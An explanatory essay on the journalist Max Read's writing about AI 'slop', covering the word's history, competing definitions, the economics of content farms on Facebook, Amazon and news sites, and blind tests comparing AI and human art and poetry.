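# Max Read on AI slop and the economics of generative content farms

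## What has Max Read written about slop, and what does he mean by the word?

Max Read is a journalist and screenwriter who publishes *Read Max*, a roughly twice-weekly newsletter about the internet, the technology industry and popular culture. He worked at the news and gossip site Gawker from 2010 to 2015 and became its editor-in-chief, according to Brooklyn Magazine's *People in Your Neighborhood*, and then edited Select All, New York magazine's technology site. In *Welcome to Read Max*, he says he writes about the odd ways the internet shapes how people think, feel and organize. He was interested in online fakery well before he took an interest in chatbots. WNYC, the New York public radio station, lists him as a guest on segments about bot traffic, fake clicks and fake businesses in December 2018 and January 2019.

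Since 2024 Max Read has written at length about slop, which in everyday use means cheap, low-quality material made in bulk, usually with generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request). Most people see it in a feed, the stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook or TikTok selects for each user, largely by predicting what will hold that person's attention. Platforms track attention as engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and viewing time. A content farm produces large amounts of cheap material to collect advertising money or platform payments. Content farms existed before generative AI and relied on freelance writers, most of whom they can now do without.

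### "Drowning in Slop"

Read's main piece of reporting on slop is *Drowning in Slop* (2024), a feature in the September 23 to October 6, 2024 issue of New York magazine. The magazine's website ran the same text as *The Internet's AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*, on September 25 according to Wikipedia's *Slop (artificial intelligence)*. The print subtitle states the thesis that a "thriving underground economy" is clogging the internet with AI garbage, and that the problem will get worse. Read was describing a trade rather than a series of accidents by careless chatbot users.

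The feature opens with the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, whose editor was receiving stories straight out of ChatGPT. Read then defines slop as the "low-rent, scammy garbage" that people make with AI and that turns up in more and more places online, and he calls it "akin to spam". So the word implies both AI origin and some bad faith. The comparison with spam also fits the economic thesis, since one more junk email costs almost nothing to send and a spammer can profit even when nearly every recipient ignores it.

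### Where the word came from

Fifteen months later, Merriam-Webster's editors made "slop" their word of the year, which prompted Read to ask whether he knew what it meant. *What is "slop," exactly?* (December 2025) begins with a short, mostly accurate history of the word.

Read writes that the slang's distant origins are probably on 4chan, an anonymous message board where users coined "goyslop" in 2016 as an antisemitic joke-word for processed and fast food, based on the conceit that Jews feed it to gentiles. That origin is uncertain. Language Log's *Ask LLOG* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, notes that Wiktionary lists "goyslop" only as a possible source, and traces the modern sense to the older one of feed for farm animals. The post cites a 1747 essay, written on behalf of pigs, against the "nauseous Slop" of distillers and brewers. That is a little earlier than in Merriam-Webster's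 chronology, as reported by the German broadcaster DW, where "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and food waste in the 1800s. 4chan may have contributed the habit, which Language Log treats as new, of attaching "slop" to another noun with a sneer at whoever does the feeding.

In Read's account, "slop" next came to mean low-effort online content, a sense he credits to the YouTuber Pyrocynical and his fans. Know Your Meme's *Slop*, the encyclopedia entry he quotes, supports that credit. In a podcast clip from April 2023, Pyrocynical described the videos on his second channel as slop for the trough and his viewers as piggies. But according to the entry, people were already using the word for AI material and extended it to reaction videos from 2023. Wikipedia also places early uses for AI pictures around the release of image generators in 2022. Read claims only that the *close* association with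 AI came later, so he is not exactly wrong, but the two senses seem to have developed side by side rather than one after the other.

He dates that close association to early 2024 and names two people, the pseudonymous AI writer deepfates and the programmer Simon Willison, though their posts are from May. On May 6, deepfates predicted in a tweet that "slop" would enter the dictionary as "spam" had. O'Toole recorded the tweet in *Word* (2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and also found that Robert Evans had already written of "AI-generated slop" in Rolling Stone on January 27. On May 8, Willison (2024) adopted the word in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, giving as his example an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. By June, The New York Times was explaining the term, using Google's advice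 to put glue on pizza as an example, in a passage that Bach (2024) copied to the same mailing list in *Slop*.

Willison says he did not invent the word and only helped to popularize it. That May, he told the Guardian that before people had the word "spam", it was not clear to everyone that unwanted marketing messages were bad behavior. He hoped the word "slop" would help people see unreviewed AI output the same way.

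Merriam-Webster defines "slop" as "digital content of low quality" that is usually produced in quantity with AI. The Economist chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025 (Axios, *"Slop" to the top*, 2025), and the American Dialect Society did the same in January 2026 at a meeting of more than three hundred people (Zimmer, *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, 2026). The society's definition also includes "slop" as a combining form for anything mass-produced that lacks value (*ADS 2025 Word of the Year (WOTY)*, 2026). Read's essay is about this wider usage.

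### "Fully optimized"

Read accepts the dictionary definition as a description of what most people mean by "slop". In the essay, he presents his own 2024 wording as what your parents would think of if you said the word to them. He is bothered by its use as a suffix. People speak of "Marvel slop", "Netflix slop", "fantasyslop" (interchangeable wish-fulfilment novels) and "friendslop" (cheap co-operative video games), and Read had caught himself calling modern cars "carslop". Humans can make all of these without AI. *Sloppy Theorizing*, a teacher's post on a university course site, describes a New York Times piece that also applied the word to build-your-own lunch bowls and fast fashion. The adjectives that come to mind, such as cheap, forgettable, predictable and lifeless, describe how slop feels, but Read wants to know what produces that feeling.

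Read defines slop as whatever has become "fully optimized" to its domain, to the point where it has no texture or character left. It starts with a product designed to be as easy as possible to make, sell and consume. Read thinks the product becomes slop in the fullest sense once most competitors adopt the same strategy, because nobody can then tell one maker's version from another's. Slop is therefore largely a property of a whole field, and one formulaic film in a varied market would be a weak case of it.

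He draws a comparison with online card games like Hearthstone. When new cards arrive, somebody works out a deck that wins and is cheap to assemble, and many other players soon copy it. The deck may be perfectly good, but it is dull to face for the thirtieth time.

The AI pictures that circulate on Facebook with a plea about somebody's birthday fit this description. The plea attracts likes and comments, which spread the post further through the feed, and anyone who sees that it works can copy it in minutes. Formula film scripts also fit. The screenwriting manual *Save the Cat* lays out a standard sequence of plot turns, and Read regards scripts that follow it as optimized for the writer, the executive and the audience at once, but also as rote. His third example is crossover SUVs, which look alike because aerodynamic efficiency pushes manufacturers toward much the same shape.

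Read then extends the word to baseball's defensive shift (moving fielders to where a batter usually hits) and the body plan of the crab, or "crustaceanslop". He is joking by this point, but the crab shows an ambiguity in his definition. It counts as slop if the word covers anything fully optimized to a domain, but not if slop must also be *for* easy consumption, since nobody designed the crab to be easy to sell. Read does not settle whether that second condition is required.

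Read was also not the first to associate slop with optimization. In July 2024, Ryan Broderick was already writing about Marvel slop and Netflix slop in his newsletter Garbage Day. He proposed that slop feels worthless and forced upon people and, most crucially, that it feels "optimized to be so", in a passage Willison quoted at the time. Read keeps the optimization but doesn't require slop to feel forced upon people, so his definition can include a car that people choose and pay for. A separate essay on the forum LessWrong, *slop and beauty and infinite power*, suggests that novelty could resist optimization, since only one person can be first. That seems right on Read's account, but the novelty doesn't last long. The first birthday picture may have had some character, which it lost as it was copied.

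### Hammers, cars and rival definitions

Read says he is not "wholly bought in" on his own proposal. Some things are better for being fully optimized. Everyone makes more or less the same hammer because the design works, and he asks whether that makes the hammer "toolslop". A driver who wants a car that starts every morning and does not care what it looks like would have no complaint about the crossover either. Whether an optimized thing counts as slop seems to depend on what somebody wanted from it, which is not part of his definition.

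A Bluesky user called squarely rooted, whom Read quotes, suggested narrowing the term to "a low-to-zero marginal-cost substitute for something valued", or something that its sellers push as a replacement for craft. Marginal cost is the cost of one more item. This definition excludes the hammer, which isn't a substitute for anything better, and the crossover, because each additional car is expensive to build. It still includes the birthday picture. A streaming service can show a masterpiece to one more subscriber for almost nothing, so the relevant cost has to be that of making another new work. On that reading, a human-made true-crime documentary is a doubtful case, because it has a crew to pay. Read worries instead that if satisfied drivers are enough to show that the crossover isn't slop, satisfied viewers should be enough for Netflix documentaries. That is a fair objection, but it weakens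 his own definition at least as much.

Kevin Baker, whom Read also quotes, calls slop a "negative platonic form". A Platonic form is the ideal that particular things imperfectly match. Baker's version is the outline that remains after you remove everything that distinguishes a thing from others of its type. Colin Fraser had made a similar point in statistical terms in March 2025. In a line that Willison collected, he said slop is about "collapsing to the mode", the most common value in a set of data. This idea describes the sameness of AI pictures very well, but it would again count a factory-made hammer as slop, because nothing distinguishes one such hammer from another.

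Willison's definition is much narrower: slop is AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed, which excludes anything people make themselves. He is enthusiastic about language models and wanted to distinguish his own use of them from the rude kind. His test is therefore a rule of conduct for people who share AI content, and an incomplete description of what appears in the feed. When a reader asked how a picture could be "unwanted" if hundreds of thousands of people liked it, Willison replied that he had added the word to distinguish slop from more ethical uses. A page owner who picks the best of ten AI-generated birthday pictures has, strictly speaking, reviewed it, so it wouldn't count as slop. Willison does not always keep to the test himself. When University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI comments in a Reddit debating forum, he called the result "grade A slop"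 while granting that people had reviewed the comments first.

His test works better than Read's for slop sent to people who have to read it. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg of curl, an open-source data-transfer tool, announced an instant ban for anyone submitting security reports that the project judged to be AI slop, because such reports were swamping it. Willison quotes this alongside a later remark from Bluesky that slop takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. Read's definition misses these reports because they are hard to consume. It also fits poorly with the Clarkesworld submissions that open Read's own feature, since they pleased nobody and took up an editor's time.

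Applied to the same five cases, the definitions come apart like this:

| Definition | AI birthday picture | Formula film script by a person | Crossover SUV | Hammer | Unchecked AI bug report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless reliability is what the buyer wants | Yes, which he counts as a weakness | Hardly |
| squarely rooted | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
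| Baker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Willison | Only if nobody reviewed it | No | No | No | Yes |

The academic paper *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) also starts from the lack of a clear definition of slop or a way to measure it. It observes that readers can judge a text to be slop even when no AI produced it. This favors Read, because it means readers are not reacting to AI origin alone.

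### From a technology to a culture

Read keeps his definition despite its gaps because he thinks it emphasizes how people consume slop as well as how others make it. He writes that slop is "probably" better understood as a symptom of the feed, the binge-watch, the subscription service and a general culture of convenience than of a single technology. He suggests that generative AI may be a product of a culture of slop rather than the cause of one.

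This is a change from 2024, when AI was part of the word's meaning. *notes on slop*, an essay in an etymology newsletter, reaches nearly the same conclusion. It describes "AI slop" as algorithmic slop that happens to be AI-generated, and says YouTubers such as MrBeast were already making the algorithmic kind. Read's definition is broader because it includes the crossover, which no recommendation algorithm designed.

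Under the 2024 definition, a platform could get rid of slop by detecting and removing every AI-generated post. Under the 2025 definition, it would have to change what its feed rewards, because human-made posts with the same qualities would otherwise replace the AI-generated ones.

Read's claim that slop does not need AI is well supported, since content farms ran on freelancers for years. He also suggests, with a "maybe", that slop culture gave rise to generative AI, but this has much less support. The only mechanism he offers is the stage of training in which human reviewers grade a model's answers, which he thinks pushes its output toward the safe and the instantly pleasing. That could explain why so much AI output resembles what already did well in feeds. It would not explain why anybody built the technology, and Read does not try to show that it does.

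## Who makes slop, and who pays them?

Sending ChatGPT's science fiction to Clarkesworld was a poor way to make money. The magazine pays 12 cents a word, so a 1,000-word story would have earned $120 if the editor, Neil Clarke, had bought it. But Clarke could recognize the stories by their odd plotting and inert prose. He told Read he had received dozens of versions of one plot, in which three scientists save the Earth. Some still included the prompt. By February 2023 the magazine was on track to receive as many AI-generated stories as legitimate ones, and Clarke closed submissions. Over the following months he and some volunteers built a crude spam filter.

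Clarke said the senders were following advice. Tangermann's *Editors of Sci-Fi Magazine Disgusted* quotes an interview with Read in which Clarke blamed people "waving a bunch of money" in YouTube and TikTok videos and promising viewers they could earn it with ChatGPT. If he is right, many of the senders were themselves customers of a get-rich-quick trade. Someone who makes such a video can earn money from its viewers even if no magazine buys a story.

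The "underground economy" in Read's subtitle therefore includes both people who make slop and people who teach others to make it. Jason Koebler, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, documented both groups on Facebook a month before Read's feature appeared.

### How a Facebook picture earned money in 2024

Koebler's 404 Media investigation, *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, opens with Gyan Abhishek, a YouTuber, scrolling on a giant touch screen through a Facebook page with 112,000 followers. The page consists almost entirely of AI images of emaciated people, starving children and natural disasters. Speaking in Hindi, he tells viewers to set up a similar page and collect the Performance Bonus, which Facebook paid to page owners according to how their posts did. Koebler found hundreds of similar videos. Their creators earn advertising money from YouTube and sell courses and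 lists of prompts.

Abhishek suggested starting with the image prompt "poor people thin body", according to Tangermann in *Investigation Finds Actual Source of All That AI Slop on Facebook*. Most of the pictures came from Microsoft's AI Image Creator. Some makers copied Hindi prompts from WhatsApp groups, ran them through Google Translate and pasted the English into the generator, so they did not need to know their audience's language.

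Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, which summarizes Koebler's findings, describes people in Pakistan, India, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia posting dozens of images a day. Some ran several accounts and used software to post hundreds. Steady posting could lead to an invitation to Facebook's bonus program. Facebook paid nothing directly for a popular picture unless the person who posted it was in the program.

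A new page has few followers, so the maker depends on the feed to find an audience. Renée DiResta of Stanford and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown studied this step in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024). They used Facebook's published figures to show that "unconnected" posts, those from people, pages and groups a user has no link to, rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. They suspect that the software promotes AI images because it predicts that people will engage with them. Their own feeds filled with such images after they clicked on a few.

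Facebook or advertisers on an outside website could pay page owners. To earn money from advertisers, page owners use captions to direct people to the first comment, where they have pinned a link to a site "absolutely loaded with ads", as Koebler put it in 404 Media's *Zuckerberg Loves AI Slop Image From Spam Account That Posts Amputated Children*. Google often supplied the ads. Futurism's *Smooth Sloperator* describes a marketer named Cunningham who similarly posts AI pictures of houseplants and recipes on Pinterest and Facebook that lead to his AI-made websites.

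Meta, Facebook's owner, told Koebler that many of the images broke no rules and that, if nobody was boosting them with bots, the bonus program was working as intended. X had a similar problem. Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop* cites the outlet's report from a month earlier that people in Vietnam were running large numbers of AI bots to collect a share of X's revenue.

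### The 125 pages

DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the median page had 81,000 followers and the mean was 146,681. Houses and cabins were a theme on 43 pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. One picture combined two popular formulas, showing Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!" It drew 209,000 reactions. A picture of a kitchen, from a page that used to be about cooking, got 40 million views and was among Facebook's ten most viewed posts that quarter.

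DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages into spam, scam and "other creator". Spam pages mostly sent people to outside sites, some of which seemed largely AI-written. Scam pages offered products that did not exist or tried to get personal details from commenters. The "other creator" pages posted AI images in bulk without saying so, but the researchers had no clear evidence that their owners were manipulating anyone.

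The pictures cost almost nothing to make, but some makers stole pages that already had an audience. Fifty of the pages had changed their names, often from one on an unrelated subject. "Life Nature" had been the page of a touring band with about 9,400 followers. It took its new name on December 29, 2023, and gained more than 300,000 followers in the first week of January, which is hard to explain without fake accounts. The band's booking agent told Koebler that somebody had hacked the page. Other pages had belonged to a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and a horse business.

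DiResta and Goldstein acknowledge most of their study's limits. They found pages by searching for repeated captions, following links between pages, taking tips from Facebook users and watching their own feeds, so the sample is not representative of AI images on Facebook. They identified AI images by eye, looking for errors such as extra hands and for long runs of pictures in one style, so they missed the work of careful makers. The captions were overwhelmingly in English. They also interviewed no page owners and saw no financial records, so their study shows how the pages operated and how far they reached, but not how much they earned.

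### The maker's accounts

Koebler's reporting does contain some figures for income. A maker's position comes down to a short formula:

**profit = items × (average engagement × pay rate − cost per item)**

Abhishek pointed to a picture with 700 likes and said it must have earned $100, because Facebook paid $100 per 1,000 likes. That is wrong even by his own rate, which would give $70. Another tutor, Carry Techmind, put the rate at $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes. At that rate, the picture earned:

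- 0.7 × $3 = $2.10 at the low end
- 0.7 × $10 = $7.00 at the high end

Koebler had seen several payment screens and thought Abhishek's figure greatly exaggerated. A tutor who sells courses has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Seven dollars is still a reasonable return on a picture that takes a few minutes. Each item mainly takes the maker's time, which is worth less where wages are low, while the pay rate depends partly on where the viewers are. Abhishek tells his students to aim at Americans because advertisers pay more to reach them. A maker in India or Vietnam can therefore earn money from a rich country's advertising market while paying a poor country's living costs. A maker in Ohio could post the same pictures and get the same likes, but probably wouldn't find the work worth doing.

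Earnings also varied widely around the average, from a few cents for some posts to hundreds of dollars for others. On one podcast, a maker showed that a picture of a train made of leaves had earned $431, and someone on the program said that people "don't even make this much money in a month". At Techmind's rates, that would take between about 43,000 and 144,000 likes. Suppose a maker posts 30 pictures a day for 30 days, and 899 of them earn five cents each while one earns $431. The month's total is about $476, and nine-tenths of it comes from one picture. Nobody can know beforehand which picture that will be, so it makes sense to post as many as possible.

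The formula leaves out beginners without an invitation to the program, whose pay rate was zero and who might already have paid for a course. It also assumes that engagement doesn't depend on how many other people are posting. Once thousands of makers copy a caption that works, each should expect a smaller share of the attention. The makers seem to know this, because they keep changing subjects, which is very close to Read's comparison with online card games. In August 2024 one told Koebler that he planned to move on to "American news", and by the time of a later article, quoted in *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop*, flattering stories about Musk had become the new strategy.

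### Kindle books

Amazon pays for sales and reading rather than likes, so customers have to choose a book before its maker earns anything. Its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, pays authors 70% of the price of an ebook that costs between $2.99 and $9.99, less a delivery charge, and 35% outside that range. A 99-cent ebook earns its maker about 35 cents. Authors can also enroll a book in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription library, where Amazon divides a monthly fund among them according to how many pages subscribers read. The rate in recent years has been a little under half a cent a page, so when a subscriber finishes a 200-page book, its maker earns somewhat less than a dollar, which is still more than twice the earnings from a 99-cent sale.

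Both arrangements favor a large catalog. Keeping a title on sale costs nothing, and a subscriber pays nothing extra to try a few chapters of an unfamiliar book. *Surf's Up in Slop City*, an essay on the decline of book reviewing and publishing institutions, quotes Alexandra Alter's New York Times report on a romance author, Ms. Hart, who used AI to produce more than 200 novels in a year. Some authors in Alter's report could generate a novel in under an hour.

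But even a large catalog earns nothing if nobody finds the books. Constance Grady, in a passage that Willison collected in April 2024, wrote that garbage ebooks do not make much money and that it is possible to lose money on a 99-cent one. People made their money by teaching students how to produce them. Hart's output is compatible with this warning because romance readers read many books and often know exactly what they want, which gives a fast author a market that a beginner with one AI-generated book on a random subject lacks.

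One way around the problem is to imitate a successful book. The maker publishes a "workbook", summary or biography with the book's or author's name in the title, so that it turns up when customers search for the original. Some buy it by mistake or assume that the author approved it. The imitator is using an audience that someone else built, much as the people behind "Life Nature" did. DiResta and Goldstein cite a March 2024 NPR report on authors' complaints about the growing number of AI "scam" books on Amazon.

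Amazon's main response came in September 2023, when it limited publishers to three new titles a day and began requiring them to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations. Amazon does not have to pass this information on to customers, and publishers do not have to disclose AI help, such as editing, with books a person wrote. The limit stops somebody uploading hundreds of books overnight but still allows 1,095 a year, more than five times Hart's output.

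### Networks and companies

Willison (2024), summarizing Koebler, thought the Facebook images came mainly from individuals following YouTube influencers. That fits what Clarke told Read about the submissions he received. But Koebler also found larger operations that posted with automated software, and most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns groups and companies.

Facebook's payments have since changed. In October 2024 Meta announced Facebook Content Monetization, a single program to replace the Performance Bonus and two ad-revenue-sharing schemes. It closed the old programs at the end of August 2025. The new one covers short and long videos, photos and text posts, and it still pays according to performance, so people still have an incentive to post whatever attracts attention.

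Makers who earn from outside websites do not need the program. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that sends readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe to websites that publish invented news. The network has published 355,296 posts since 2025, including 3,919 on May 4, 2026. Its operators created and renamed pages in synchronized batches and reused one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. More than half of the posts the researchers checked on the network's Canadian-news pages were false or unsupported.

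The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 267 each. That is modest compared with the crab picture, and the median page has only 11,000 followers. The network relies much more on the number of items it publishes than on average engagement. Its income comes from advertisers who do not know they are paying it. Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges place the adverts, and Lavigne and colleagues found Canadian companies and public bodies among the advertisers. They do not give the network's total revenue, so it is hard to say whether its operators are getting rich or earning ordinary wages.

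Slop makers don't need Facebook. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that DoubleVerify, a firm that checks online advertising, found more than 200 websites that a single group had built to carry adverts. The operators had left their AI prompts exposed in the sites' code. Anyone can copy a prompt, but running 200 sites and getting adverts onto them looks more like the work of a small company than of a person with a phone.

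The only overall figure for slop revenue on YouTube is a rough estimate. In November 2025 Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, looked at the 100 most popular channels in every country, about 15,000 in total, and judged that 278 of them showed nothing but AI slop. It estimated that together they earned $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. Kapwing used public data rather than the channels' financial records, and advertising rates vary so much between countries that the real total could be well above or below this. The estimate suggests that a few hundred makers may earn a good living, but it doesn't show what a typical one earns, because Kapwing only looked at channels that had already succeeded.

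Brown Brothers Media is the clearest case of slop as a company's main business. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded it in the early 2020s and ran it from Vietnam, where living and labor were cheap. The A.V. Club's *Read This* notes that the company first relied on gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and other Southeast Asian countries. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports, citing former insiders, that the company fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it took up generative AI. It bought established publications such as *Space Daily*, *Silicon Canals* and *VegOut* and filled them with AI articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. In 2025 the company said its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, which would bring in $100,000 a month at only $2 per thousand views.

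The purchases fit the formula. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that the company bought more sites as it automated more of its writing. Once an article costs almost nothing, a company gains little by making it cheaper, and what it lacks is a name that readers already trust and search engines already rank highly. The founder of *VegOut* had spent about ten years building such a name before she sold it. A hacker can take over a band's Facebook page and an imitator can put a bestseller's name on a workbook, but buying a newspaper-like site legally takes capital. In that part of the trade, cheap AI gives an advantage to whoever can afford to buy a reputation.

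This company is quite different from Clarke's picture of people chasing a payout they saw on TikTok. "Underground" doesn't quite describe it either, since it announced an acquisition in a press release. But it published under the names of invented journalists and experts with false credentials, and it deleted large amounts of material once the reporters began asking questions.

Despite its size, the company seemed to depend on Google for most of its traffic, and its articles often occupied the top places in the "For You" tab of Google News. When the reporters first approached Google, it gave them a generic comment and did not seem to take any lasting action. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that this appeared to change after the reporters published, and that by September 30, 2026, thirteen days after the first story, Brown Brothers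 Media had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

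## Do people want slop, and can an AI company sell it to them?

Everyone in the slop business needs people to look at what they publish. Read thinks people look because they generally like what they see. Since 2023 he has argued that most AI-generated images are kitsch, meaning art that is comforting, obvious and easy to like.

### Spiral Town

Read first made this argument about a picture he thought was a little better than the rest. "Spiral Town" shows a medieval village whose shadowed walls form a spiral. A Reddit user called MrUgleh made it with ControlNet, an addition to the image generator Stable Diffusion that lets users supply a shape to guide the picture. One repost on X got 9 million views. The investor Paul Graham wrote that, for him, AI art had passed the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

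In *What A.I. art spiral images tell us about A.I. (and art)*, Read contrasts the spiral images with a picture of the Mona Lisa painting Leonardo da Vinci, made by someone who also sold a $10 guide to prompting. He thinks pictures like the Mona Lisa one offer nothing "beyond flattery and comfort" and a feeling of having been moved. He gives two reasons why so much AI art is like this. Many of the people posting it are influencers who want popular pictures to promote some other business. The software also produces "a kind of weighted average" of the images in its training data, and its developers add guardrails because they don't want challenging output.

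Imitators soon used ControlNet to hide words and internet memes in all sorts of scenes. Read thinks they copied the trick but lost whatever had made the original interesting.

The averaging argument is rather loose. An image generator does not blend its training pictures, and "Spiral Town" came from the same software as its dull imitations, so what people asked for and chose to share must matter a good deal. A more direct technical reason for the prettiness is that Stable Diffusion's developers did its later training on pictures that a scoring program, built from human ratings, had marked as attractive.

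### How training rewards the agreeable answer

Read's later essays put more weight on what companies do to a model after it has learned from its training data. The main technique he has in mind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which works roughly like this for a chatbot:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and human reviewers choose the one they prefer.
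3. The developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

In the standard version, the difference between two scores predicts what a reviewer will choose:

**P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

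Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. The formula counts how many reviewers prefer an answer but not how much they care. Suppose seven out of ten reviewers mildly prefer a smooth poem, while the other three love a strange one. The smooth poem gets a lead of about 0.85 points, and training then makes that sort of poem more likely for everybody, including the three who loved the strange one. This explains fairly well why the output is safe and uniform.

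The computational linguist Alexander Koller agrees with Read about the result, and in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2025) he calls the mass appeal of AI art the successful result of RLHF. But RLHF does not require blandness, since a company could hire poets as reviewers and tell them to reward surprise.

In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, Read discusses the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that there is little money in better prose and that no company will give up coding or mathematical ability to get it. Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than other models but which OpenAI soon withdrew because it was slow and expensive to run. Read compares chatbot prose with the smooth, knowing blurbs that overworked editors used to write for the front pages of magazines. Readers found the blurbs easy to read and advertisers found them safe, and most professional writing is mediocre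 for much the same reason.

This is a real change from 2023. If averaging makes AI writing dull, the technology may be unable to produce better writing, but if the cause is weak demand, a company could probably do better whenever somebody was willing to pay. Read admits the averaging theory may still be true "for all we know", but says nobody has seriously tried to build a model that is great at writing.

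### Fifty pictures and ten poems

Read's *People prefer A.I. art because people prefer bad art* covers two blind tests that appeared within days of each other in November 2024.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran the first, with about 11,000 participants. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, he explains that he showed them fifty pictures in Renaissance, 19th-century, modern and digital styles and asked which were AI-generated. The average score was 60.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants also chose a favorite. The two most popular pictures were AI-generated, as were six of the top ten. Even among the 1,278 people who said they utterly loathed AI art, the pictures chosen most often were AI-generated.

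The favorites do not show that most people preferred AI art, because with fifty pictures to choose from, one could come first with a small share of the votes. AI pictures also dominated the Impressionist group, which people liked. When Alexander removed the Impressionist pictures, human artists took the top two places, although AI still had four of the top ten.

Read objects that Alexander "stacked the deck". Alexander acknowledges that he left out AI images with mangled hands or garbled text, most pictures in the recognizable style of the DALL-E image generator, and human works with obvious giveaways. He also concedes that the test does not represent AI art as people usually encounter it. Two hobbyists, Jack Galler and Ryan Wise, made 17 of the AI pictures. Read thinks that if anyone involved was "good at art", it was them, though he doesn't think they were.

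His other objection is that people were looking at compressed reproductions. The test included Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, a painting in the Louvre that is about 12 feet by 16 and loses a lot as a small file on a screen. The objection applies to the old paintings but not to the digital ones, which their artists made for screens. It also matters less for slop than for art in general, since people scrolling through Facebook see everything as compressed files.

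Read doesn't dispute that people like AI pictures and find them hard to spot. He says he could easily pick out the work of esteemed artists and had trouble only with the rest, because the bad human art looked so much like the AI art. But he had already seen much of the answer key, so this is only his impression. Alexander's figures support him a little, since professional artists scored 66% and those who also hated AI art scored 68%.

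Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the second test, published in *Scientific Reports*. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, notes that Porter and Machery kept the first five poems for each poet, whatever their quality. The complaint about hand-picked work, which applies to Alexander's pictures, therefore doesn't apply to these poems.

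Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports two experiments. In the first, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and correctly judged which were real about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. Those who knew nothing about who had written the poems rated the AI ones higher on average. But this experiment used only ten poems, five of them by humans, so a different selection might have produced a smaller gap or none.

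About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. They used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times to explain their guesses about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. Porter and Machery concluded that people preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Read accepts this, but he doesn't think ease is the same as quality. He finds the imitation of Walt Whitman cloying and shallow, though it got the highest rating for overall quality, ahead of Shakespeare and Dickinson.

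He also suggests that people look for the wrong clues, since strangeness and difficulty now point to a human author more often than to an AI one. The poem that readers most often mistook for AI was by T. S. Eliot. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found that a simple rule based on verse form and rhyme would sort about 88% of the poems correctly, because nearly all the AI imitations were in rhyming quatrains.

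### Do people prefer bad art?

Read writes that people prefer kitsch to art "by definition". In 2023 he had defined kitsch as the art that is easiest to like. Under that definition, no experiment could show people preferring something else, and calling the winning picture kitsch does not explain why it won. The claim in his title then follows mostly from his definition.

The claim that people like kitsch can be tested if there is a way to identify kitsch without asking how popular it is. Koller uses Tomas Kulka's definition, under which kitsch shows a subject that arouses stock emotions, makes it instantly recognizable, and adds little to what the viewer already feels or thinks about it. People could in principle find such things boring. On this reading, Read's view has some support, because the readers' comments point to difficulty as a reason for their choices. Davis suggests that more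 accessible poets, such as Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, might have done better against ChatGPT. If they did, ease would explain much of the result, and it would be hard to maintain that people prefer *bad* art, since some of those poems are both easy and good.

More recent tests have had similar results without settling the question. The psychology paper *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* reports that participants could not tell AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a blind test with stories written with GPT-5, and readers correctly identified about half the stories as human or AI. In *Some musings on AI creative writing*, Furret objects that a person usually selects the AI work for such tests, which is the problem Read saw in Alexander's test.

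Alexander drew a different lesson from his results. He grants that people who dislike AI art may be tired of bad examples, or may have a better eye than he does. A digital artist he knows explained that an AI picture Alexander liked, of a ruined gateway, was full of details that made no sense. But he also thinks it very human to admire prestigious people and look down on whatever seems "too new or low-status", for reasons that have little to do with the picture.

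The poetry experiment gives him some support. People rated the poems more highly when they believed a human had written them, whether or not one had. But the experiment does not show that status explains the higher ratings, because readers might value a poem more simply because they believe somebody meant it.

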